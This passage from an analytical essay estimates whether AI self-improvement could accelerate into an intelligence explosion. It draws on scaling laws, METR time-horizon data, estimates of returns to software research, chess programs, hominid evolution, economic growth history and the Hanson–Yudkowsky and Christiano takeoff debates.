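A small change in error can produce a large change in time horizon because long tasks give a system many chances to fail. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in 2025, which Tadepalli uses to justify treating time horizon as a threshold. In this model, a system has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. If that chance is 1%, the system has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a human about 69 minutes. If it is 0.5%, the system has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 139 minutes.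 Halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon, however low the rate already is.

This doesn't mean that the right-hand column of the table is the correct one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system can finish tasks that take humans arbitrarily long, not that it is arbitrarily capable.

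To model the feedback loop, we need to know how much research output rises with measured capability. Once we include that link, the choice of capability unit doesn't affect the result. Suppose one extra point on the index raises research output by 10%. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so it raises research output by about 54%, which is an elasticity of 0.62. If we measure capability by time horizon instead, doubling effective compute makes the horizon 1.37 times as long. The same 54% rise in research output then implies that doubling the horizon raises output about 2.6-fold. The elasticity of research output to effective compute is still 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues note that rescaling capabilities changes the separate links in the loop but not their product.

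The growth path in the previous section assumed an elasticity of one, because doubling efficiency allowed twice as many researchers to run. With an elasticity of 0.62, the loop would accelerate only if r were above about 1.6. Someone who expects a fizzle could therefore make a serious argument that capability gains do little for research. But supporting it would require evidence about research, which the small exponent of a scaling law does not provide.

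The elasticity can also change as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If a system can only do tasks that take an engineer one minute, tripling that horizon to three minutes hardly helps a laboratory, whereas tripling it from one day to three might help a great deal.

### When the curve itself moves

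A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more compute with a given method. Better methods shift the whole curve, and AI researchers in a self-improvement loop with fixed hardware would be working to find such methods. The 90-fold or 49-fold increase needed to halve the reducible loss is therefore an increase in effective compute, which better software could supply without new chips.

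The simplest assumption is that a better method multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training models with and without various past improvements. They compared a modern Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. They also put older components back into the Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed.

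Most of the component changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the gains partly overlapped. If the gains had multiplied, these changes and the switch from the LSTM would together have saved a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9.

The benefit of switching from LSTM to Transformer grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target loss, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the reduction is 352-fold. Moving from Kaplan's split between model size and data to Hoffmann's reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct. An earlier estimate put the improvement from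 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but on small models Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold.

The study extrapolates from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters to a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, at which a well-balanced model would have about 10 billion parameters. That is still well short of the largest models, since GPT-3 used more than 20 times as much compute in 2020. The size of the 352-fold gain depends heavily on the fitted slope for LSTMs, and few people have tried to make LSTMs scale well. In the study's sensitivity test, the two changes still account for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

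If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a laboratory trains the same design every year on more chips. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays twofold. A forecaster who chose the LSTM as a baseline would therefore report rapid software progress, even though nobody had invented anything.

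This hinders a software-only loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Researchers may also overlook a method that looks mediocre in small experiments but would work well in a large run.

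The extreme case probably overstates the problem. A laboratory whose chip supply stopped growing tomorrow would still own enough chips for frontier-scale training, so it could use discoveries that help only at that scale. Scaling laws can also change shape. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which careful selection of training data made error fall exponentially with the amount of data instead of as a power law. Still, if past gains came mostly from moving to larger scales, we should expect software to improve more slowly once compute stops growing.

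### How much of the time-horizon trend comes from software

Whitfill and colleagues separate the effects of software and compute in METR's time-horizon data. They first compare models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family are trained in nearly the same way, so differences between them come mainly from compute. This comparison gives the exponent of 0.454, which means that doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

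They then ask how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the time horizons that METR has measured, and subtract the growth in physical training compute. This leaves software progress of about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli takes from this work an estimate that software accounts for 46% of time-horizon growth, with a range of 31% to 71%. If software improves 3.5-fold a year and accounts for 46% of the growth, training compute must have grown about 4.4-fold a year, which is consistent with other estimates of four- to fivefold.

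The uncertainty is large, however, with a 95% interval for software progress of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. Only two model families determine the exponent, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of those time horizons from other benchmarks. The curve also seems to level off somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress depends on compute for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of a laboratory's research compute halves the growth of the time horizon, including the part due to software. The 46% would therefore continue without growth in training compute only if research compute kept growing at the same rate. In that case METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, would double about every 285 days. Whitfill and colleagues chose to make software progress depend on compute knowing that this excludes a software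 intelligence explosion, so their result isn't evidence against one.

The software share is also a remainder, so it includes whatever the count of training compute leaves out. Kwa and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to use more compute while working on a task. If a newer model has a longer time horizon because it uses more compute on each task, this method counts the gain as software progress.

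### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Developers also let models use more inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses on a task, mostly by generating a long chain of reasoning before answering.

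Much less is known about the returns to these two uses of compute. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that scaling laws for reinforcement learning were still largely unpublished, so outsiders have had to rely on a few charts that companies chose to release.

Ord argued in 2025 that the returns on reinforcement-learning compute are poor. He compared OpenAI's published charts for o1 and found that a given rise in test score took about twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement-learning compute as in inference compute. A gain that takes 100 times the inference compute would then take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pretraining, they cannot afford another hundredfold increase for some time. The drawback of extra inference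 is that the user pays for it again on every task.

Part of this argument depends on measuring gains in percentage points. In Ord's own model of constant failure rates, a system that improves from 50% to 80% success on one-hour tasks roughly triples its time horizon. Improving from 80% to 95% adds only half as many points but more than quadruples the horizon. Practical gains could therefore be growing even when test scores rise in a straight line.

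Later evidence also suggests that the early returns were considerable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though at a much higher inference cost. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023, the period in which reasoning models arrived. The faster doubling counts against the idea that progress was stalling, but it doesn't settle the dispute about returns, because laboratories may have used enough extra compute to achieve it even with the poor returns that Ord describes.

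A better reply on inference is that the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls about 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. At that rate, reasoning that needs 100 times more compute than is practical today would become practical in about four years. The estimate is based on a few openly available models over a short period.

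Older data suggest that scaling up training improves models more than scaling up inference. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study to estimate that one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth between 16% and 35% more inference compute. Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points, so it would be worth between 9 and 90 times the inference compute. They warn that this estimate combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models, and the 2023 study predates reasoning models.

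If the stock of chips is fixed, these uses of compute compete. If every AI researcher thinks ten times as long about each problem, the laboratory can run only a tenth as many researchers at once. Reinforcement learning also takes up chips, but only during training, and every copy of the model then has the improvement. A laboratory that plans to run a million copies may therefore accept poor returns to a single training run.

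### Converting a claimed gain into effective compute

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has raised its models' time horizon from 4 hours to 24 in six months, mostly through better software. We can estimate the effective compute behind the claimed increase as follows.

1. Test both systems with the same inference budget per task. Suppose that the new system then manages only 16 hours, because the rest of the gain came from letting it think for longer.
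2. Convert the remaining gain with a measured exponent. A fourfold longer horizon is two doublings, and at 4.6 times the effective compute for each, it takes about 21 times the effective compute.
3. Divide by the growth in physical training compute. If the new system used three times as much, software has to account for the other factor of seven.
4. Repeat the conversion in another unit. A 21-fold increase should also add about 20 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the new system gained only 8 points, that corresponds to a 3.4-fold increase, which the extra training compute almost explains by itself. The longer horizon would then be a gain on METR's kind of task and might not extend much further.
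5. Try other plausible exponents. If the curve levels off for large models and the exponent is 0.35, the same fourfold horizon needs about 53 times the effective compute, and software has to account for a factor of about 18.

Suppose the index also shows a sevenfold improvement. At the earlier trend of 3.5-fold a year, software would take about a year and a half to improve that much, so the laboratory, which took half a year, has moved about three times as fast. One fast half-year could come from a single good idea, or from a method that works only at the scale the laboratory has just reached. To find out whether the new system speeds up further research, the laboratory would have to give some research teams the old system and others the new one, with the same number of chips, and compare how much they improve the next model.

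## Inferring the curve from brains, chess and economic history

Before AI systems did any AI research, evidence about the returns curve had to come from other things that improved over time. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky lists about a dozen, including brains, chess programs, computer chips and the world economy. Some improved exponentially as investment grew exponentially, while others improved only linearly. He concludes that no single law covers them all, and that the choice of which case most resembles self-improving AI determines the answer. None of these cases involves a researcher that redesigns itself, so each is evidence about only part of the self-improvement loop.

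### Hominid brains

The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and most of that growth took place over roughly five million years. Yudkowsky argues from this history as follows:

1. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout. Cleverer hominids did not make mutation and selection any cleverer.
2. *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million years to become *Homo sapiens*. If each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the one before, the second would have taken 32 million years.
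3. So steady selection did not bring shrinking gains.
4. A self-improving AI faces a similar curve, but its effort increases as it improves. It should therefore speed up where evolution went at a steady pace.

The second step assumes that the two advances were about equally large. Yudkowsky admits that his choice of fossils is open to objection. He answers that brain size, tools and throat anatomy all seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising pace, though he offers this as an impression rather than a measurement.

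He has two better arguments against shrinking gains. The first starts from the brain's energy use, which is around 20% of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain design would have let the brain shrink and saved food. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better designs made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

The second comes from population genetics. Suppose a mutation gives its bearers a fraction s more offspring than average. The probability that it spreads through the whole population is about 2s, and in a population of N, spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 100,000, the probability is about 6% and spreading takes about 768 generations. A mutation with a tenth of that advantage is a tenth as likely to spread and takes ten times as long. If later improvements to the brain had brought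 much smaller advantages, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

If ability rose linearly under constant selection, and an AI's research effort is proportional to its ability, the loop would produce the steady exponential growth of the bond equation (r = 1 in the research equation), not an explosion. For the growth rate to rise, either the gains from selection must have been increasing, or research output must rise more than proportionally with ability.

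Yudkowsky himself raises caveats that make increasing gains hard to establish. Selection on brains probably intensified as hominids came to compete more by intelligence, so progress that accelerated over time may have grown only linearly with the total amount of selection. Sexual selection could also have rewarded small differences in intelligence out of proportion to their practical use.

The other possibility looks more promising, since humans have four times the brain volume of chimpanzees and accomplish far more than four times as much science. But much of this difference may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate across millions of people and which a species can acquire only once. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important ones. For example, humans cannot copy a skill directly from one brain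 to another or add brain tissue when a problem is hard. These limits are reasons to expect further gains, but they don't indicate how large the gains would be.

The fossil evidence may also be biased, because it can be observed only on planets where intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes far more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hardest lock as on each of the others. An improbable step in our past could therefore look easy. He thinks the interval from *Australopithecus* to humans is too short to contain such a step, so the bias matters mainly for earlier stages.

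Finally, engineers don't have to follow evolution's route. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, but engineers make wheels easily. Yudkowsky infers that building intelligence should be easier for engineers than for evolution at every stage. Even if it is, the two curves can have different shapes, so steady progress by evolution doesn't imply steady progress by engineers. The hominid record is good evidence against a universal law that each gain in intelligence is ten times as hard to achieve as the last, but it is much weaker evidence about r.

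### Bigger brains, faster brains and more brains

A project with more computing power could run a larger AI system, run the same system faster, or run more copies. Yudkowsky informally ranks running more copies as the least valuable of these, and expects better design to beat all three.

The evidence on brain size is limited. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in how the brain works. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so humans would have appeared much sooner if *Australopithecus* had needed only a larger brain. Among living people, brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, but childhood nutrition could affect both. Yudkowsky is confident only that hominids did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size to reach human intelligence.

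To estimate the effect of adding people, Yudkowsky uses a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a team on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest member could have alone, but Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, and he says this weakens the evidence substantially. The players also could not copy a good player's skill to everyone else, as AI systems could. The penalty for adding people may therefore be larger than the penalty for adding copies of an AI, so the λ of human research teams may not apply to AI.

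Faster thinking helps when thinking is the slowest part of the work. Yudkowsky points out that many laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that the researchers' time limits progress there more than equipment does. Astronomers, by contrast, schedule every minute on a large telescope, and thinking twice as fast might not speed up their work if they still have to wait for their turn.

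### Chess programs

Chess lets us separate the effects of hardware and software much more clearly than fossils do. When the same program runs on faster computers, each doubling of speed lets it look a roughly constant distance further ahead and adds a roughly constant number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Linear gains in rating therefore take exponentially more computing power, which is the relationship assumed in the fizzle argument.

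But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one. If doubling a program's speed adds 60 points, its odds against a fixed opponent improve by about 41%, so they grow as the square root of computing power. As with the measures of language models, we can't tell from either Elo ratings or odds how much research a system could do, and playing chess better doesn't make a program better at writing chess programs.

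Software has at times improved faster than hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and, by Yudkowsky's figures, ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3, a later program for desktop computers, had a rating of 3,202 at about 2.4 billion. A player rated 500 points above an opponent would be expected to score about 95%. If each doubling of speed again adds 60 points, the 500-point gain is worth about 320 times the computing power. Rybka also used a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power, so its software was about 1,600 times as efficient.

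That number is only a rough illustration. Rybka's rating comes from tournaments between computers, whereas Deep Blue is known for a few games against one human opponent. The count of operations also leaves out the custom chess chips that did much of Deep Blue's searching.

Chess shows that poor returns from brute force can coexist with large gains from better methods. Kasparov examined about two moves a second and was still a close match for Deep Blue, so the exponential growth in computation comes from a particular way of searching, not from chess itself. But people made all the improvements to these programs. Chess can therefore help us estimate how much software progress a given amount of human work produces, as later researchers have done, but it can't show what happens when the programs take over that work.

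### Growth modes in the world economy

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Each period multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. If another such transition occurred, the economy might double in days.

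The forecast is very sensitive to how one reads the last transition. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson puts the industrial doubling time at about 15 years, which means growth sixty times as fast as under farming. He also suggests that the transition is unfinished and that the doubling time is heading towards six years, or growth 150 times as fast as under farming. Another sixtyfold speed-up from 15 years would give a doubling time of three months, while another 150-fold speed-up from six years would give about two weeks. An earlier announcement of the work, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, allowed anything from one month to four years. Two transitions between three modes are too few to narrow this down much. Hanson also made the forecast conditional, with the proviso "if one takes seriously the model", quoted in *A note on historical economic growth*.

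The same history can also look like one accelerating process, with no separate jump from farming to industry. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, and later ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. By his figures, the acceleration stopped around 1975, and doublings have taken longer since.

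It may not be possible to decide between these accounts statistically. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had published a model of this history, wrote that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposes a further check, which is whether the long era of hunting and gathering shows one fairly steady rate of growth, as his model predicts, but he describes the data for that era as "pretty poor" too.

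Still, in both accounts, growth has sped up enormously before. The change from farming to industry happened while human brains stayed much the same, so we can't dismiss a large future speed-up merely because recent growth has been steady. Hanson also forecasts dramatic growth, and he differs from Yudkowsky mostly over what would cause it and who would share in it.

### One project or many

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the two argued about whether self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. He asks why anyone who wouldn't invest in UberTool should believe that a small AI project could do the same.

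Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for the people who build computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

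Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop was weak because his tools helped people work but did not produce better minds to design the next tools. The distinction is fair, but it makes Engelbart a poor test of either position, because a weak loop would fail to take off whether or not small insights matter.

Hanson also argues that leaders tend to pull far ahead when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and less far when competitors can copy one another. He thinks the leaders in farming and industry gained a smaller advantage than those in earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky largely accepts this, noting that China could grow faster than Australia by importing existing knowledge, whereas chimpanzees fell further behind because they did not receive hominid genes. He expected AI designs to be too different for much sharing, but admits that he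 moved towards Hanson's view because chess programs improved faster once developers published their code.

The size of a lead also depends on the speed of growth. If a project's capabilities double every year, a one-week lead makes it about 1.3% more capable than its rivals, but if they double every day, the same lead makes it 128 times as capable. Hanson's examples all come from periods when rivals had years to catch up, so they don't rule out a large lead in a much faster process. They do put the burden on Yudkowsky to show that growth would become that fast inside one project before its rivals learned to copy it.

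### Christiano's argument from continuity

Christiano (2018) later argued for the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*, without relying on Hanson's growth modes. He argues that it is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. He therefore predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

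*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate between the two, gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, or growth of around 3% a year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, so a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense would be faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is again the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a moderate change in the brain led to mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at either could go unused for a long time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company with excellent products that forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales jump when it finally does. AI companies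 constantly look for useful abilities, so they should leave fewer such gaps. Yudkowsky concedes that optimising for general ability should change the curve somewhat, but not that it makes the curve smooth.

Christiano also says that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops don't work that way, since a nuclear pile behaves very differently with a multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001.

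The two cases differ greatly only after many rounds. Starting from a single burst of neutrons, ten rounds leave 99% of them in the first case and 101% in the second. After 10,000 rounds, almost none remain in the first case, while the second has about 22,000 times the original number. In a nuclear pile, 10,000 rounds can pass quickly. But if a round of AI improvement includes a training run of several weeks, a system just above the threshold would look almost the same as one just below it for years. Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds only if rounds are very short or the return rises well above one soon after crossing the threshold.

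Christiano's argument also has a gap, because continuity alone doesn't determine the timescale. Yudkowsky complains that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model in which progress is continuous but AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Economic output also may not reflect what AI can do. If regulators delay self-driving cars, for example, output could stay on trend while the systems improve rapidly. Christiano's prediction about world output could then fail even if he is right that capabilities improve continuously.

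### Can we extrapolate a rate measured on humans?

Much of this dispute is about method. Around 2001 Yudkowsky asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart of falling computing costs followed the same trend even after computers had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because the trend measured how fast human engineers could solve a series of problems, and faster engineers should solve them sooner. If researchers thought a million times as fast as humans, they would do a year's thinking in about half a minute, and it would be strange if the next generation of chips still took 18 months.

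He connects this to the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the American central bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that to predict the effects of a new policy, economists should model the underlying causes that the policy doesn't change. Similarly, a growth rate measured while human brains stayed the same may not hold once the researchers themselves improve.

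Hanson distrusts the remedy, arguing that causes and abstractions are easy to invent and that we should first show they work on cases we know well. He favours the "outside view", forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the present one. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year than by imagining this year's plans.

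Yudkowsky accepts forecasting from similar past cases for Christmas shopping, where one year is much like another. For self-improving AI, people disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil chose computer chips, Hanson chose farming and industry, and others chose failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky also thinks Hanson's forecast of how fast the economy will double is more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. But Yudkowsky's own alternative has the problem Hanson describes, because his ranking of size, speed and design rests mostly on judgement and gives no growth rate.

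The Lucas critique supports Yudkowsky's claim that the old rate may change, but we can't use it to predict how much, or whether the new rate would keep rising. The research equation is a compromise between the two sides, since it keeps λ and β from past work and changes only who supplies the research. This is better than extending a growth rate, but the critique applies to the exponents too, because the human value of λ partly reflects how badly people share what they know, and β reflects which ideas human researchers find hard. An estimate of r from human research is therefore a reasonable starting point for AI research, but it could be too high or too low.

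## Estimating the returns to software research on fixed hardware

Human researchers have been improving software for decades, so we can try to estimate r from their record. The usual method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that produced it. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, so they fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people count as progress and as research.

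### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the research equation, the growth rate of software is proportional to R^λ / A^β. More research pushes it up, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. If software has been improving at a steady rate, these two effects must have cancelled out:

λ × g_R = β × g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research input and g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency. Rearranging gives:

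r = λ / β = g_A / g_R

As before, each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of 1.10. Logarithms are needed because r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If efficiency triples while research input doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.58, rather than 3 / 2, or 1.5.

The division underestimates r when software progress is speeding up and overestimates it when progress is slowing down. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so the true r is 1.2, and research input has long grown by 23% a year. A boom then raises its growth to 2.3-fold a year. Software progress speeds up only gradually, because its speed depends on the amount of research being done, which takes time to build up. Over the first three years of the boom, the division gives an r of about 0.5, which wrongly implies a fizzle.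 This error could affect real estimates, because the rapid hiring at leading AI laboratories began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

With measurements from many dates, researchers can fit the whole equation and do without the steady-growth assumption. Few fields have such data.

### From chess to language models

Computer chess is one of those fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used the records of Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. They converted these gains into computing power by working out how much extra computation would have improved the old version by the same amount. They measured research input by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, and Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*,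 gives a standard error of 0.15. Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from these figures. The chess data therefore favour a fizzle but don't rule out acceleration. Erdil and colleagues also report that dividing the growth rates would have overestimated r, probably by a lot.

They found a statistically significant link between testing and progress, but could not tell how much of it was due to testing causing progress. A promising new idea, for instance, might prompt a burst of tests. The 0.83 figure is also hard to apply to a loop on fixed hardware, because every test takes computing time as well as a programmer's idea, so the figure measures the return to people and computers together.

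For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress over several years. They started with a wide range of plausible values for r and used that one rate, together with growth in the number of people publishing on the subject, to narrow it. Their 90% intervals are:

- 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision
- 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, measured by how much experience a system needs
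- 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation
- 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems

Only the last interval lies entirely above one, and those programs have little to do with language models. It is also impossible to check from a single data point whether the equation fits. For these reasons, Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result. Still, the returns look high by the standards of research in general. The same summary gives estimates of only 0.25 to 0.32 for the American economy as a whole.

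Eth and Davidson combine these results with a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, though most programmers and graduates do not spend their time inventing algorithms. They then allow up to a doubling of r because improvements in training combine with improvements made afterwards, and up to another doubling for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their final range for r is 1 to 4.

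Tadepalli lists this range for Eth and Davidson, but it describes research with growing computing power. Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 when they hold hardware constant. This lower range is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, and 1 is near its middle.

Davidson and Houlden take the computer-vision estimate of 1.4 and adjust it in five steps:

1. They double it to 2.8, because a developer can use more efficient training to produce a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.
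2. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and fine-tuning.
3. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow.
4. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that become available at each new scale of hardware. An OpenAI study that held performance fixed found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in the study behind the original 1.4, so they multiply by 9/16.
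5. They lower it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

They then allow for an error of a factor of three either way, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The final 1.2 is close to the starting value only because large adjustments nearly cancel. The upward adjustments alone would give 4, and the downward ones alone would give about 0.4.

The doubling in the first step assumes an elasticity of two between effective compute and research output. The earlier example based on the Epoch Capabilities Index assumed an elasticity of 0.62. With that value, this step would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.9. There is hardly any evidence from AI research itself that favours one value over the other.

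In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the single-rate method to language models and estimated returns of 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision they estimated 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09). They measured research by counting published papers, while Erdil and colleagues counted authors, which may explain part of the difference from 1.4.

Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of papers in one field leaves out ideas from others. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and much of the inspiration for these came from computer vision. If research in the other fields has grown more slowly than the paper count, so has total research input, and the true r is higher than estimated. They also note that earlier estimates of this kind put λ above one, which would mean that doubling the number of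 researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They consider this unrealistic and attribute it to limited data, but hope that the ratio is still roughly right.

Tadepalli's is the only one of these estimates that relies mainly on the efficiency of running models. He divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a staff growth rate of 0.86 and gets 1.07.

| Estimate | Progress | Research input | r | Range |
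|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Playing strength, converted to compute | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Training efficiency | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
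| Eth and Davidson, fixed hardware | Several fields, adjusted | Several measures | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | Authors, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running efficiency | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The estimates in the table are less independent than they seem. Two of the sources (Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden) draw on the computer-vision result of Erdil and colleagues, and their ranges reflect judgement rather than sampling error. The many central estimates close to one are therefore weak evidence that r is close to one.

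### How fast software improves

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey by Ho, collects estimates of how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen. Ho's earlier work with colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 3 a year for the main training phase, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 64. Later estimates that include more recent models are mostly between 3 and 20. His best guess, counting all phases of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

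Many of these estimates come from picking a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and drawing a line through them. The line is often fitted to only a handful of models, which can make the estimate unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would give an implausible rate of software improvement, about 240-million-fold a year.

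More elaborate statistical models have a different weakness. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is false. Whitfill argues that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine, or raise it substantially.

The highest estimates may measure how fast models catch up with earlier ones, rather than the progress at the frontier that the loop needs. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025. "Catch-up" means reaching an ability that some earlier model already had. One way to catch up is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance while using 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than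 thirtyfold if we ignore the compute used to train the larger model. But distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the one it imitates, so a laboratory at the frontier cannot use it in the same way to get further ahead.

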